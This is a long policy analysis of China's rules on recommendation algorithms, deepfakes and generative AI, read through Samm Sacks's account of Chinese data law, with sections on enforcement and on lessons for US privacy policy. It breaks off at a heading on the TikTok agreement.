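# Samm Sacks on China's rules for algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI

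## Who Samm Sacks is and what the three Chinese rules require

Samm Sacks is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy. She has held senior fellowships at New America, a Washington think tank, and at the Paul Tsai China Center, which is part of Yale Law School. Her biography at DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy, lists earlier work as an analyst and Chinese linguist in the US intelligence community. She then led China technology analysis at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and launched Siemens's industrial cybersecurity business in Asia. In her *Testimony of Samm Sacks* (2023) to a House subcommittee, she disclosed that she also advises corporate clients on China's technology policies. Those clients may include companies that have to comply with the policies. She has been writing a book for the University of Chicago Press on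 data and trust in the US-China rivalry. The American Academy in Berlin, where she lectured in spring 2025, described the book as unfinished at the time, and it does not appear to have come out since.

Between March 2022 and August 2023, China brought into force three sets of rules on artificial intelligence: one on recommendation algorithms, one on deepfakes and other synthetic media, and one on generative AI. Sacks appears to have said little about them directly. Her December 2021 testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, her February 2023 House testimony and her January 2023 interview in ChinaTalk's *China's Data Policy and Digital Governance Future* all deal with data law, and she names none of the three sets of rules in them. This is partly because the generative AI rules did not yet exist. In the interview she did discuss how auditors vetted by the US government might check TikTok's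 recommendation algorithm.

Her account of data law is still relevant to the AI rules. Article 1 of each rule lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law among its legal bases, and she has spent years explaining these laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the Chinese internet, is also the lead regulator for both the data laws and the AI rules. But any conclusions about feeds, deepfakes or chatbots drawn from her account are inferences from what she said about data.

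### The algorithm provisions

The CAC issued the algorithm provisions with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. The English text by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, uses "recommendation" broadly to cover personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, the dispatching systems that assign orders to couriers, and algorithms that generate content. The provisions apply to any company that uses one of these to provide an online information service in mainland China.

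Much of the text concerns what people see. Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and prominently display content that reflects them on front pages, in hot-search lists and in pop-up windows. When they find unlawful information, they must stop its spread, delete it, keep records and report it to the authorities. They may not generate fake news or fake likes and comments, manipulate search rankings to influence public opinion, or use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

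A second group of duties protects users, workers and shoppers. Under Article 17, a provider must either offer a version of the service that does not target the user's personal characteristics or give the user a convenient switch to turn recommendation off. Users must also be able to delete the tags the system has attached to them. Article 21 bars companies from using a customer's habits or preferences to impose "unreasonably" different prices or terms, but does not define "unreasonably". Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch gig work to protect workers' pay and rest and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay and set working hours. The article sets no minimum wage or maximum shift. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, connect it to public anger over the dangerous conditions that dispatching algorithms created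 for delivery drivers.

Toner and colleagues note that the final version dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

The fines are small. For breaches of some duties, including the opt-out, regulators first warn the company and order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,600 to $16,000 at the time), unless another law already sets a penalty. The provisions set no fines for breaches of the duties on mainstream content, pricing and gig work, so regulators apply other laws.

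### The deep synthesis provisions

Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The CAC and the industry and police ministries issued the *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2022) on 25 November, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. The rules obviously target deepfakes, but their definition also names question-and-answer dialogue, text-to-speech and music generation. *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the full translation in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, sets out duties for both the company that offers such a service and the "technical supporter" that supplies the technology behind it.

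Providers must verify their users' identities, for instance by mobile or identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish. They must review both users' inputs and the resulting outputs, by machine or by hand.

Under the consent rule, the provider of a tool that edits faces or voices must prompt the user to notify the person whose face or voice is edited and to obtain that person's separate consent. The article does not require the provider to check that the user did so.

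Providers must attach a technical mark to everything their users generate or edit, in a form that does not interfere with use. They must also add a conspicuous label where the result could mislead the public, including for chatbots that imitate people, synthetic voices, face swaps and realistic virtual scenes. Nobody may remove or hide either mark. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out more detailed labelling measures and cite both earlier rules as their basis.

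### The interim measures on generative AI

The CAC issued the third rule, the interim measures on generative AI, on 13 July 2023 with six other agencies, including the state planning commission and the ministries of education and of science, according to Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023). The measures took effect on 15 August.

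The generative AI measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that customers reach through a programming interface. A company, university or research institute that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public is exempt. For example, the measures would not cover a bank that runs a language model only for its own staff, or a laboratory that trains a model and never releases it. They do cover services offered to mainland users from abroad, and if such a service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

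The duties begin before launch, with training data. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Providers must also take effective steps to improve the data's accuracy, objectivity and diversity. If people label data by hand, the provider must write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work.

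On content, providers and users must uphold the "Core Socialist Values". The measures prohibit output that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes ethnic hatred or spreads false and harmful information. Providers must also work to prevent discrimination based on race, faith, sex, age and other traits.

Article 9 may matter more to a company's lawyers than the list of banned topics, because it makes the provider responsible as the *producer* of the content. A chatbot's operator is therefore liable for what the chatbot writes, whereas a platform that hosts posts can at least point to the users who wrote them. If illegal output appears, the operator must stop it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. For labels on images and video, the measures refer back to the deep synthesis provisions.

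### The registry and the security assessment

All three rules require a filing in the CAC's algorithm registry and a security assessment for services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization" capability. These terms predate the AI rules and would cover nearly all popular consumer apps. *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (Creemers, 2018) translates the CAC regulations that define them, which list forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and mini-apps, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or could move people to act.

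The AI rules leave the details of the security assessment to "relevant" state provisions, and the 2018 regulations set out a general procedure.

1. The company assesses its own service or hires an outside body to do it. It examines, among other things, how it verifies identities, what logs it keeps, how it stops unlawful information and how it would assist the police.
2. It fixes the weaknesses it finds and writes a report.
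3. It submits the report to the local cyberspace office and the police. For a new service or a new function, the report is due *before* launch. Where a surge in users or a spread of unlawful content has triggered the assessment, the company has 30 working days.
4. Officials review the report on paper. They can ask for more information, order a fresh assessment or inspect the company on site.

Under the algorithm provisions, a company must file with the registry within 10 working days *after* it starts the service. It submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display in its app or on its website. If the filed information changes, the company must update it within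 10 working days.

The public sees little of what companies file. Sheehan and Du found that the first published filings usually ran to one page. The entry for the "hot search" list on the microblogging platform Weibo described a sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity multiplied by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have guessed. Regulators get more. Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies must name every data set used in training, give its source, and declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They found no sign that companies hand over the code.

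The interim measures for generative AI refer only to the existing filing and assessment, but Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer, describes a second, much harder filing that developed alongside the first in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. By their account, the ordinary filing is largely a formality, but for a public-facing model the authorities then ask for a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for data labelling, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office, and may have to retrain the model several times before officials are satisfied. The lawyers' accounts conflicted on some points, including whether the company or the CAC starts the second filing, and the procedure was still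 changing.

### A worked example: a video app

A hypothetical company launching a short-video app with a personalised feed in mainland China would be subject to the algorithm provisions. It would also meet the public-opinion test, because the 2018 regulations name short video, so it would have to submit a security assessment report before launch and file the feed's algorithm within 10 working days afterwards. The app would have to let users turn off personalisation and delete user tags, and its front page would have to carry content in line with official values.

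A year later the company adds a filter that puts one person's face on another's body, which is deep synthesis. The company must now verify the identity of anyone who uses the filter, prompt them to get consent from the person whose face they use, and put both a technical mark and a visible label on each clip. It must carry out a security assessment both because the tool edits faces and because it is a new function on a service that can influence opinion. It must also file the filter's algorithm and declare the biometric input. If it licensed the face-swap model from another firm, that firm has to file as a technical supporter. App stores must check the assessment and the filing. The interim measures may also apply, since they define generative AI as technology able to generate images or video, which a face swap arguably does.

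The video company might next add a chatbot that answers questions about the videos. While only employees can try it, the chatbot is exempt from the interim measures. Once the public can use it, the measures apply in full, and the company is responsible for the training data and every reply. The deep synthesis provisions still apply, because they cover dialogue. Bit Wise reports that most generative models go through the ordinary filing under those provisions, and that Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once as the technology behind products for business clients. The video company would make its ordinary filing, complete its security assessment and then very probably face the second filing, with its keyword list and test accounts. It could put the feed online before registering the algorithm, which it must do within two weeks, but it can't launch the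 chatbot until officials have tried the model.

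## What Sacks says Beijing wants from its digital rules

Sacks's account of data law suggests why three rules led by one regulator cover concerns as different as official values, couriers' pay and consent to face swaps. In her view, Beijing wants several things from digital regulation at once, and two of them, security and development, compete with each other.

In her December 2021 testimony to the Senate, Sacks described a national strategy to acquire data, control it and extract value from it. She warned that Chinese security services could combine stolen personnel, hotel and credit records with location data from brokers to blackmail American officials. But she also said that outsiders often view Beijing's actions solely in terms of security and neglect the economic motives.

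Her evidence came mostly from official documents. An April 2020 directive from the party and the government named data the fifth "factor of production", a basic input to the economy alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The Data Security Law has an early chapter on balancing security with development, which Sacks took as recognition that state power depends on using data commercially as well as protecting it. Officials were also grading all government and industry data by sensitivity, so that less sensitive data could circulate and help the economy grow while the rest stayed under tighter control.

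These documents show what officials say they want, but not which goal takes priority when the two conflict. On that question, Sacks pointed to regulators' failure to always enforce the strictest readings of their own cybersecurity rules, which she attributed at least partly to conflict between the two goals.

By January 2023, when she spoke to ChinaTalk, Sacks was giving more weight to ordinary domestic problems. A friend in Shanghai had told her about a meeting between a Chinese company and its regulator. When asked who managed its cybersecurity, the company named the *baoan*, the security guard. Sacks thinks this explains much of the Cybersecurity Law, because many Chinese firms had such poor defences that the state wanted someone better qualified in charge. The story is second-hand and concerns one firm, and she gave no figures for others, but it illustrates her point that a Chinese rule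 can have an ordinary purpose.

Chinese consumers had also been calling online for better protection of their data. Sacks tied both problems to growth, because Beijing wanted the digital economy to take over from low-value exports, and for that people had to feel safe from fraud online. China's leaders also regarded data as a strategic asset but did not know which company held what, so the Data Security Law made companies examine what they collected, what they shared and with whom. Sacks named a political motive too. Large troves of data give companies power of their own, and the laws gave Xi Jinping's leadership new authority over those companies as it consolidated its hold on the private sector.

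In Sacks's account, "security" covers both protecting users from fraud and theft, which helps commerce, and party control over companies and information, which can hurt it. She is not saying that security is a pretext and money the real motive. Outsiders who take the word to mean only political control will misread a good deal of Chinese law.

She does not appear to have set out the aims of the three AI rules since then. The notes to the Sinica episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) again give domestic drivers the same weight as geopolitics. She had left Yale and New America for a non-resident post at Johns Hopkins before the episode was recorded.

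Stocktaking is the one of her four motives with the most obvious counterpart in the AI rules, the algorithm registry, where companies must name their training data sets. Analysts disagree about what the registry is for. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, saw no sign in how officials implemented the algorithm provisions that they were trying to obtain companies' closely guarded algorithms. It contrasts this with Karen Hao's view in the Wall Street Journal that China seemed eager to "police algorithms directly". Hao also reported complaints from engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that CAC officials struggled with basic technical information. Officials who struggle with such information have good reason to start with an inventory. Carnegie Endowment (2023) similarly argues that each targeted rule builds regulators' know-how and that the registry makes the next rule easier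 to construct. But the filing duty depends on a service's power to influence public opinion, which would be an odd criterion for an inventory of economic assets.

### The April draft and the July text

The generative AI rules offer a better test because the draft the CAC published in April 2023 can be compared with the final version released three months later. If officials cared only about control, they would have had little reason to lighten the burden on companies between the two versions. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and AGORA has the final text in English.

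| Subject | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public, with an explicit exemption for organisations that do not offer any |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to increase them |
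| Security assessment | Every public service | Services able to influence or mobilise the public |
| Prohibited output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal, correction and a report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Profiling users from their inputs | Banned | No ban |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension or termination, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, suspension, no fine |
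| Support for industry | One general article | Several articles, covering shared computing power and public training data |

The drafters stopped requiring providers to ensure accuracy and required them only to try. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, compares the new standard to negligence, under which a provider that took reasonable care is not at fault merely because its chatbot got something wrong. The concession was large but perhaps unavoidable, because language models generate false statements and nobody can guarantee the truth of training text gathered from the internet. Officials may have made it only because they had learned how the technology works.

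The change in scope is better evidence of an economic motive. The draft already contained the words "to the public", though The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls them an important addition. The draft left it unclear whether those words covered, for example, a model that a company licensed purely for internal use, and the July text largely removes that doubt. Officials had no technical need to exempt such uses, and the exemption makes it much easier for businesses to adopt AI. The exemption does little for consumer chatbots, and neither does the narrower security assessment, because the public-opinion test covers nearly every popular app.

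Dropping the fine was mostly symbolic, because 100,000 yuan is very little to a large company and the final text still allows penalties under the data laws. The support for industry is also vague, since the July articles "encourage" and "promote" shared resources without assigning money or setting deadlines.

Other revisions made the rules stricter. The July text added the protection of national security to the stated purposes in Article 1, extended the content rules to users, and gave the CAC a way to have foreign services blocked. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, also read the new inspection article as stricter, because companies must supply actual training data and algorithms where the draft required only descriptions. The drafters relaxed engineering duties and exempted private uses of AI, but they loosened almost none of the controls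 on political speech, keeping both the "Core Socialist Values" and the provider's responsibility as producer of the content.

This pattern fits Sacks's claim that security and development compete, but it doesn't show who wanted what. Sun and Zeng think feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry, influenced the revisions. They also report that the CAC approved a final version internally on 23 May, 13 days after the consultation closed. Zhang sees an apparent compromise between the CAC and other agencies, in which the factions favouring AI development had the advantage. The China Project also stresses that the planning commission and the science ministry, both concerned with innovation, joined the CAC in issuing the final text.

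The number of signatories is weak evidence on its own, because the CAC had also issued the drafts of the two earlier rules alone and the final versions jointly. The choice of new partners is better evidence, but the same text could have come from leaders who wanted growth, from a CAC that lost an argument with other ministries, or from a CAC that asked for too much in April so it would have something to concede.

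### Control, public anger and growth

Matt Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) follows the clauses of the first two rules back to the events that produced them. He finds that both began with the party's long-standing worry about online content. Toutiao, a news app whose algorithms choose the stories, threatened the party's ability to decide what people read. Then face-swap videos caught the public's attention and made regulators think about deepfakes. Sheehan finds that China's early rules on algorithms and AI share a concern over how content is made and spread.

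Other people then added to the rules or softened them. Technology companies, for instance, persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more ominous "deepfakes". The clearest case of outside influence is the article on gig work. Sheehan and Du (2022) reconstruct its history in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*.

Meituan and Ele.me controlled almost 98 percent of China's food delivery market, and the industry employed about 6 million drivers. The companies' algorithms assigned orders and set delivery times. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation based on dozens of interviews and the work of Chinese sociologists. It found that drivers were speeding and running red lights to avoid fines for lateness. Some routes sent them against traffic. The article drew more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo within a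 month, and state media joined in the criticism. Meituan responded by giving drivers eight extra minutes. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which many people took as an attempt to pass the problem on to customers.

In July 2021, seven government bodies, including the CAC, told the platforms to stop applying the "strictest algorithm" to delivery times and use a moderate one. A month later, the CAC's draft algorithm provisions included an article on dispatching workers. Meituan later said in its registry filing that it shows customers the longest of four estimated delivery times. An employee at one of the two companies confirmed that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

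The sequence of events is good evidence that public anger put this article into the rules. But the anger came at a convenient time, as the political mood was turning against the big platforms, and Beijing began its campaign against them late that year. Sheehan and Du suspect that the same investigation might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier. When drivers tried to organise strikes themselves, the police detained them. Beijing evidently had two of the motives Sacks found in data law, answering complaints and extending control over private companies.

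Zhang doubts that the Chinese government is committed to regulating AI companies strictly, because it invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. She says the generative AI measures and recent local AI laws offer the public little protection. The measures forbid infringing intellectual property in training data, for example, but do not define infringement. She argues that they work well as a signal of the leadership's priorities, which guide investors as well as the Chinese agencies and courts that have wide discretion in enforcement. Investors needed reassurance in 2023, because Beijing's campaign against technology companies had cut the companies' market value by more than $1 trillion, the economy was slumping, and youth unemployment had passed 20 percent. Zhang concedes that the measures are a weak promise, since their title calls them "interim".

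Zhang finds the same kind of signal in data law, Sacks's own field. In September 2023, after complaints from businesses, the CAC proposed to exempt most transfers of data abroad from security assessment. Zhang also quotes a Chinese legal scholar who considers failure to develop AI the biggest threat to national security. On that view, growth is a form of security, so the conflict Sacks describes between them largely disappears.

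The three analysts differ less than their emphases suggest. They all look mainly inside China for the causes and describe bargaining among officials and companies. None doubts that the party wants to control information, and Zhang calls the fear of losing control over public discourse the major driver of China's early move to regulate AI. Sheehan and Zhang may both be right about protection, since Sheehan's best evidence that it is real comes from the algorithm provisions, while Zhang's complaint that it is weak concerns the generative AI measures.

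Sheehan, Zhang and Sacks differ over what is likely to give way under pressure. If Sheehan is right, the content duties should hold in good times and bad. Zhang's argument implies that regulators will go easy on companies whenever growth or China's position in the race with the United States seems at risk. Sacks expects a continuing negotiation with no fixed winner. Her view is probably the most realistic of the three, but it is also the hardest to disprove, because almost any mix of strict and lenient rules would fit it.

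Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020, before the rules, as a time of heavy investment in AI and minimal regulation, with the economy growing by about 6.5 percent a year. Beijing was therefore also lenient when the economy was growing quickly, so the slump of 2023 can't be the whole explanation. But even in this period, Toutiao disappeared from Chinese app stores for a time in April 2018 because of inappropriate content, which favours Sheehan's view.

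Cases in which the goals conflict would be better evidence. Zhang's claim about weak protection would be less convincing if regulators punished a leading AI company for training on personal data without consent, in a case that seriously hurt its business and involved no political content. Sheehan's account would be less convincing if they exempted a commercially important chatbot from the political content rules. Sacks's account depends more on what the ministries said to one another in 2023, which outsiders can only infer from the text. Officials were still debating how to balance limits on chatbots against innovation in December 2025, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), even though they had removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in a recent three-month period.

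## How strictly the rules are enforced, from 2021 to 2026

Sacks limited her 2021 claim about lenient enforcement, which she traced partly to the conflict between security and development, to practice "to date".

Sacks gave her clearest example in a January 2023 interview with ChinaTalk. The data localisation rules in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, require companies to store certain data on servers inside China. The rules worried companies at first, but regulators did not fully implement many of them, and many companies kept sending large amounts of data abroad. Sacks said these companies operated in a gray zone. Two laws that looked much stricter took effect in 2021, and companies expected the gray zone to disappear.

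On the day of the interview, news came that the CAC had approved its first data exports. Sacks believed one allowed a Chinese hospital to share data with a Dutch organisation for cancer research. She thought this was important because the government had long treated medical data as extremely sensitive, but she said nobody yet knew how the new laws would work in practice. This kind of flexibility also differs from the gray zone, where companies sent data abroad without the regulator's approval.

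Sacks also noted that Beijing had not used its legal tools for retaliating against foreign companies, which she attributed partly to economic pressure. That fits her claim, but a regulator can also be lenient because it is short of staff. Bit Wise reports that the CAC relaxed its security assessments for data exports in spring 2024 partly because it couldn't keep up with the applications.

Two of Sacks's other cases point the other way, though she did not present them as exceptions. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, and two days later the government ordered it to stop signing up users during a cybersecurity review, according to The Markup. Officials said Didi had failed the review and had to correct how it handled data. Sacks described this as the reason they gave "at least to the outside world", which leaves room for other motives.

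Tesla acted without such an order. Two weeks after China released its 2021 rules on car data, the company announced that it would store all data from cars sold in China locally. In her 2023 testimony, Sacks expected foreign carmakers to have more trouble getting approval to use data from Chinese roads in research abroad. The leniency she described did not extend to every sector, since the car industry was among the first that the CAC singled out for stricter data rules. Didi's experience suggests that leniency could also end abruptly for a single company.

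The gray zone has since become riskier. Xinhua's *CAC Publishes Recent Typical Enforcement Cases in Cybersecurity and Other Fields* (2026) reproduces ten enforcement cases that the CAC published in September 2026. In one, a Shanghai company had been sending customers' names, phone numbers and passwords to data centres abroad since 2022 without the required security assessment. Officials fined it, though they also faulted it for collecting more data than it needed.

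### Filing and testing before launch

Sacks's claim is about how hard officials press companies that would rather not comply. The number of filings under the AI rules is weak evidence of this, because it shows only that companies take part in the system. Changes companies make to their products are better evidence. The most direct evidence is what officials do to services that fall short, whether they delay a launch, remove an app or impose a fine.

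Kendra Schaefer, who has also written with Sacks about car data, made the most detailed count of filings. For Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, she compiled the CAC's public records of generative tools and found 3,739 entries as of April 2025. Of these, 3,234 were filed under the deep synthesis provisions and 505 under the newer, harder system for generative AI. The total leaves out recommendation algorithms but includes very simple tools, such as generators of product photos for online shops, and probably a few duplicates.

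Schaefer estimated that the entries came from about 2,000 companies, after allowing for subsidiaries, and that the CAC was adding 250 to 300 tools a month. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three, so the number of filings is a poor guide to a company's importance.

Only her figure of 505 is comparable with the CAC's own running total, which was 190 in August 2024. That total reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). The Beijing cyberspace office's *Announcement on Seven Filed On-Device Generative AI Services* (2026) records that Apple Intelligence joined the list in July 2026. The CAC separately counts apps that call a model someone else has already filed. These apps need only a lighter registration with a local office, and 955 had completed it by the end of October.

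The CAC does not publish failed filings. One of the lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise said that a company can't really fail, though some may go on retraining a model for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing. Research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them, so the 45 percent is not a pass rate.

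The tests are demanding. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) says companies must ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, ranging from inciting subversion to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly", and companies must screen the training data in a similar way. Some companies at first waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Sheehan finds enforcement much more streamlined now that officials have had years of meetings with companies, but he gives no average waiting time.

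Analysts have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Zhang wrote, based on lawyers' observations, that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan argued that regulators were running a licensing system in practice, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews suggest that Zhang's description fits the ordinary algorithm filing, while Sheehan's fits the process for public chatbots.

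Sacks found that China's data localisation rules were stricter on paper than in practice. For chatbots, the pattern is nearly the reverse. On paper, the generative AI measures call for a filing and an assessment, but officials use these to decide whether a product can launch. There is still pressure to go easier on companies. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and lower companies' compliance costs. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was thinking of reserving the harder filing for high-risk models, again because it was struggling with the number of applications.

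### The algorithm campaign and Ahmed's objection

Recommendation algorithms face no comparable test before launch, so regulators have relied more on campaigns that target a list of problems for a few months. The CAC and three other agencies ran one on algorithms from 24 November 2024 to 14 February 2025. Its targets included manipulated rankings, violations of gig workers' rights and discriminatory pricing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance*. The agencies issued a checklist for the campaign. *Algorithm Compliance from the Perspective of the "Clear and Bright" Campaign*, a law firm's guide by Cai, explains how platforms were to use it to examine and correct themselves.

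Several large platforms responded. Wang reports in *Platform Algorithms Move from "Black Box" to Transparency* that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, explained its algorithm publicly for the first time in April 2025. Weibo added short explanations to the terms on its hot-search list. Meituan announced eight changes, and said it would phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of the year, the change that matters most for drivers' safety. In August 2025 the internet regulator in Beijing ordered major platforms to publish the basic rationale, aims and workings of their recommendation algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

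This is good evidence that official pressure changes what companies do, but weaker evidence about the results, because much of it consists of the companies' own announcements.

Discriminatory pricing is especially hard to check from outside. By 2021, the CAC had proposed to stop companies from profiling customers to charge them different prices. Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley studying China's technology industry, told The Markup that year that such a ban is different from "an auditing mechanism", or from any way of documenting the practice and prosecuting it. Customers had compared fares with friends and found that they paid more for a similar ride, but the companies denied discriminating. Ahmed expected them to keep "plausible deniability" until someone made them hand over data or explain how they set prices.

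Later enforcement has only partly addressed her objection. Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that the public cannot see the self-assessments companies file. The campaign's checklist covered discriminatory pricing, but the campaign relied heavily on platforms to inspect themselves. The Beijing order produced general descriptions of algorithms, which do not show what two customers paid for the same hotel room.

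In January 2026 the market regulator and the CAC issued new platform rules. Xin explains in *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* that platforms may not use data or algorithms to charge different prices for the same goods under similar conditions. Sixth Tone calls this the clearest line yet between price discrimination and lawful promotions, after years of complaints and a landmark court ruling in 2021. But China Daily (2026) reported that Liu Jian, an official at the market regulator, had acknowledged that clear boundaries are hard to draw for platforms.

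Although the new rule makes a violation easier to define, regulators would still have to compare prices across matched accounts or examine a platform's pricing records to detect one. They do not appear to have published an audit of either kind.

### Labels, unfiled apps and penalties

The labelling measures that took effect in September 2025 are much easier to enforce. They require the hidden mark in each file to identify the provider and the item. An inspector can check for the mark and the visible label without judging what the content means or how the model works.

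In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign on AI applications whose targets included missing labels and models and apps that had skipped filing or registration. In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Xinhua's *CAC Carries Out First Phase of Campaign on AI Applications* (2026). Huawei's app store also began checking apps for filings and labels. The CAC did not say how many of the products were shut down, how many were only corrected, or how many were unfiled.

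Many companies had assumed they could freely build on a model that its developer had already filed. Zhu and Lü (2026), in *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?*, describe a company that did this and learned from local inspectors that its own product also needed a filing or registration. The campaign seems to have increased new registrations of such apps, which rose from 68 in May and June (Yicai, *988 Generative AI Services Filed by 30 June*, 2026) to 224 in September and October. Full filings barely rose, from 120 to 133.

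This is the closest parallel in the AI rules to Sacks's gray zone, because companies operated for some time without taking a step that officials later insisted on. Part of the uncertainty remains, because no public rule specifies how much a company can retrain a filed model before the retrained model needs its own full filing, according to the lawyers Zhu and Lü.

The second phase of the campaign focused on content such as fake disaster footage, impersonation and videos harmful to children. Xinhua's *CAC Carries Out Second Phase of Campaign on AI Applications* (2026) reports that officials acted against 49,000 accounts and about 2,400 websites and apps. Penalties for services that refused to remove pornographic or other harmful material from their chatbots included fines, but the CAC did not publish the amounts.

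China has also continued to add binding rules. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 added provisions on AI and fines of up to 10 million yuan, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. That is 100 times the highest fine in the algorithm provisions. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national AI rules and says that the newer ones also deal with psychological harm to users. In autumn 2026 the CAC recorded its first filing of a service that imitates human interaction, so the filing system now covers AI companions.

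Published penalties under the AI rules remain mild. Of the ten cases from September 2026, eight concerned data and network security, and officials imposed fines in six of those. The other two concerned AI, and neither led to a reported fine. A company in Sichuan had not labeled its chatbot's text and images and had skipped the security assessment, and officials ordered the chatbot offline. A company in Jiangsu had also skipped the assessment, for two websites that passed users' questions to several models. Officials warned it and ordered it to correct the problem.

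The lack of fines is weak evidence of leniency, because the generative AI measures set none of their own. But officials could have suspended the Jiangsu company's service, and the notice does not mention a suspension, which is a little closer to what Sacks described.

If concern for growth restrains regulators, they are likely to be most lenient with the companies that matter most to the economy. The published cases are not enough to check this, because the CAC chose which ones to publish and withheld the companies' full names. None of the descriptions seems to fit a leading AI developer. The leading developers may comply, or officials may settle problems with them privately. Officials have many opportunities to do so during the tests before launch.

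## What Sacks draws from China's rules for the United States

In both testimonies, Sacks argued that the United States had too few rules of its own, but she did not advise Congress to copy China's. In December 2021, she asked senators for a comprehensive federal privacy law that would limit what data any company, foreign or American, could collect and keep. Without one, she said, the country would cede leadership in setting international standards to Europe and China. She made the same case to the House in February 2023, this time naming a bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which did not become law.

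### A privacy law before app bans

Sacks's security argument starts with data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information. Even if TikTok were American-owned, it could legally sell its users' data to brokers, who could pass it on to China's security services. Banning one Chinese app would still leave other ways to get the data, including hacking. Sacks cited the credit agency Equifax, which failed to fix known security weaknesses and lost the records of 145 million Americans to hackers working for a foreign government. If the law limited how much data companies could hold, hackers would get less. She expected a full privacy law to take a long time, so in 2021 she suggested basic rules for brokers in the meantime.

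Congress has since acted on part of this with a 2024 law that bars brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversary countries, but the law sets no general limit on what companies collect.

In 2023, Sacks told the House that the security risk fell mainly on people with security clearances or access to critical infrastructure, and that the effect on economic competition might be larger. Chinese companies that gather data abroad can build AI products suited to customers in Europe or Asia, where they compete with American companies. She wanted Washington to agree on common data standards with like-minded governments and to certify companies that met them, so that data could move freely among members.

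Sacks quoted the Chinese data scholar Hong Yanqing, who had written that a deal between the United States and the European Union would put Chinese technology companies at a disadvantage because they have to run separate products for separate markets, as ByteDance does with TikTok and Douyin. She took this as a sign of what Chinese leaders fear, but one scholar's view is limited evidence of that.

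Her argument about standards applies only partly to the three AI rules. An American privacy law would overlap with China's requirements for personal data in training sets and for user tags, but it wouldn't cover deepfake labels or a chatbot's answers. It also wouldn't stop a foreign owner from adjusting what an app shows its users, which was the other main worry about TikTok.

### The TikTok agreement

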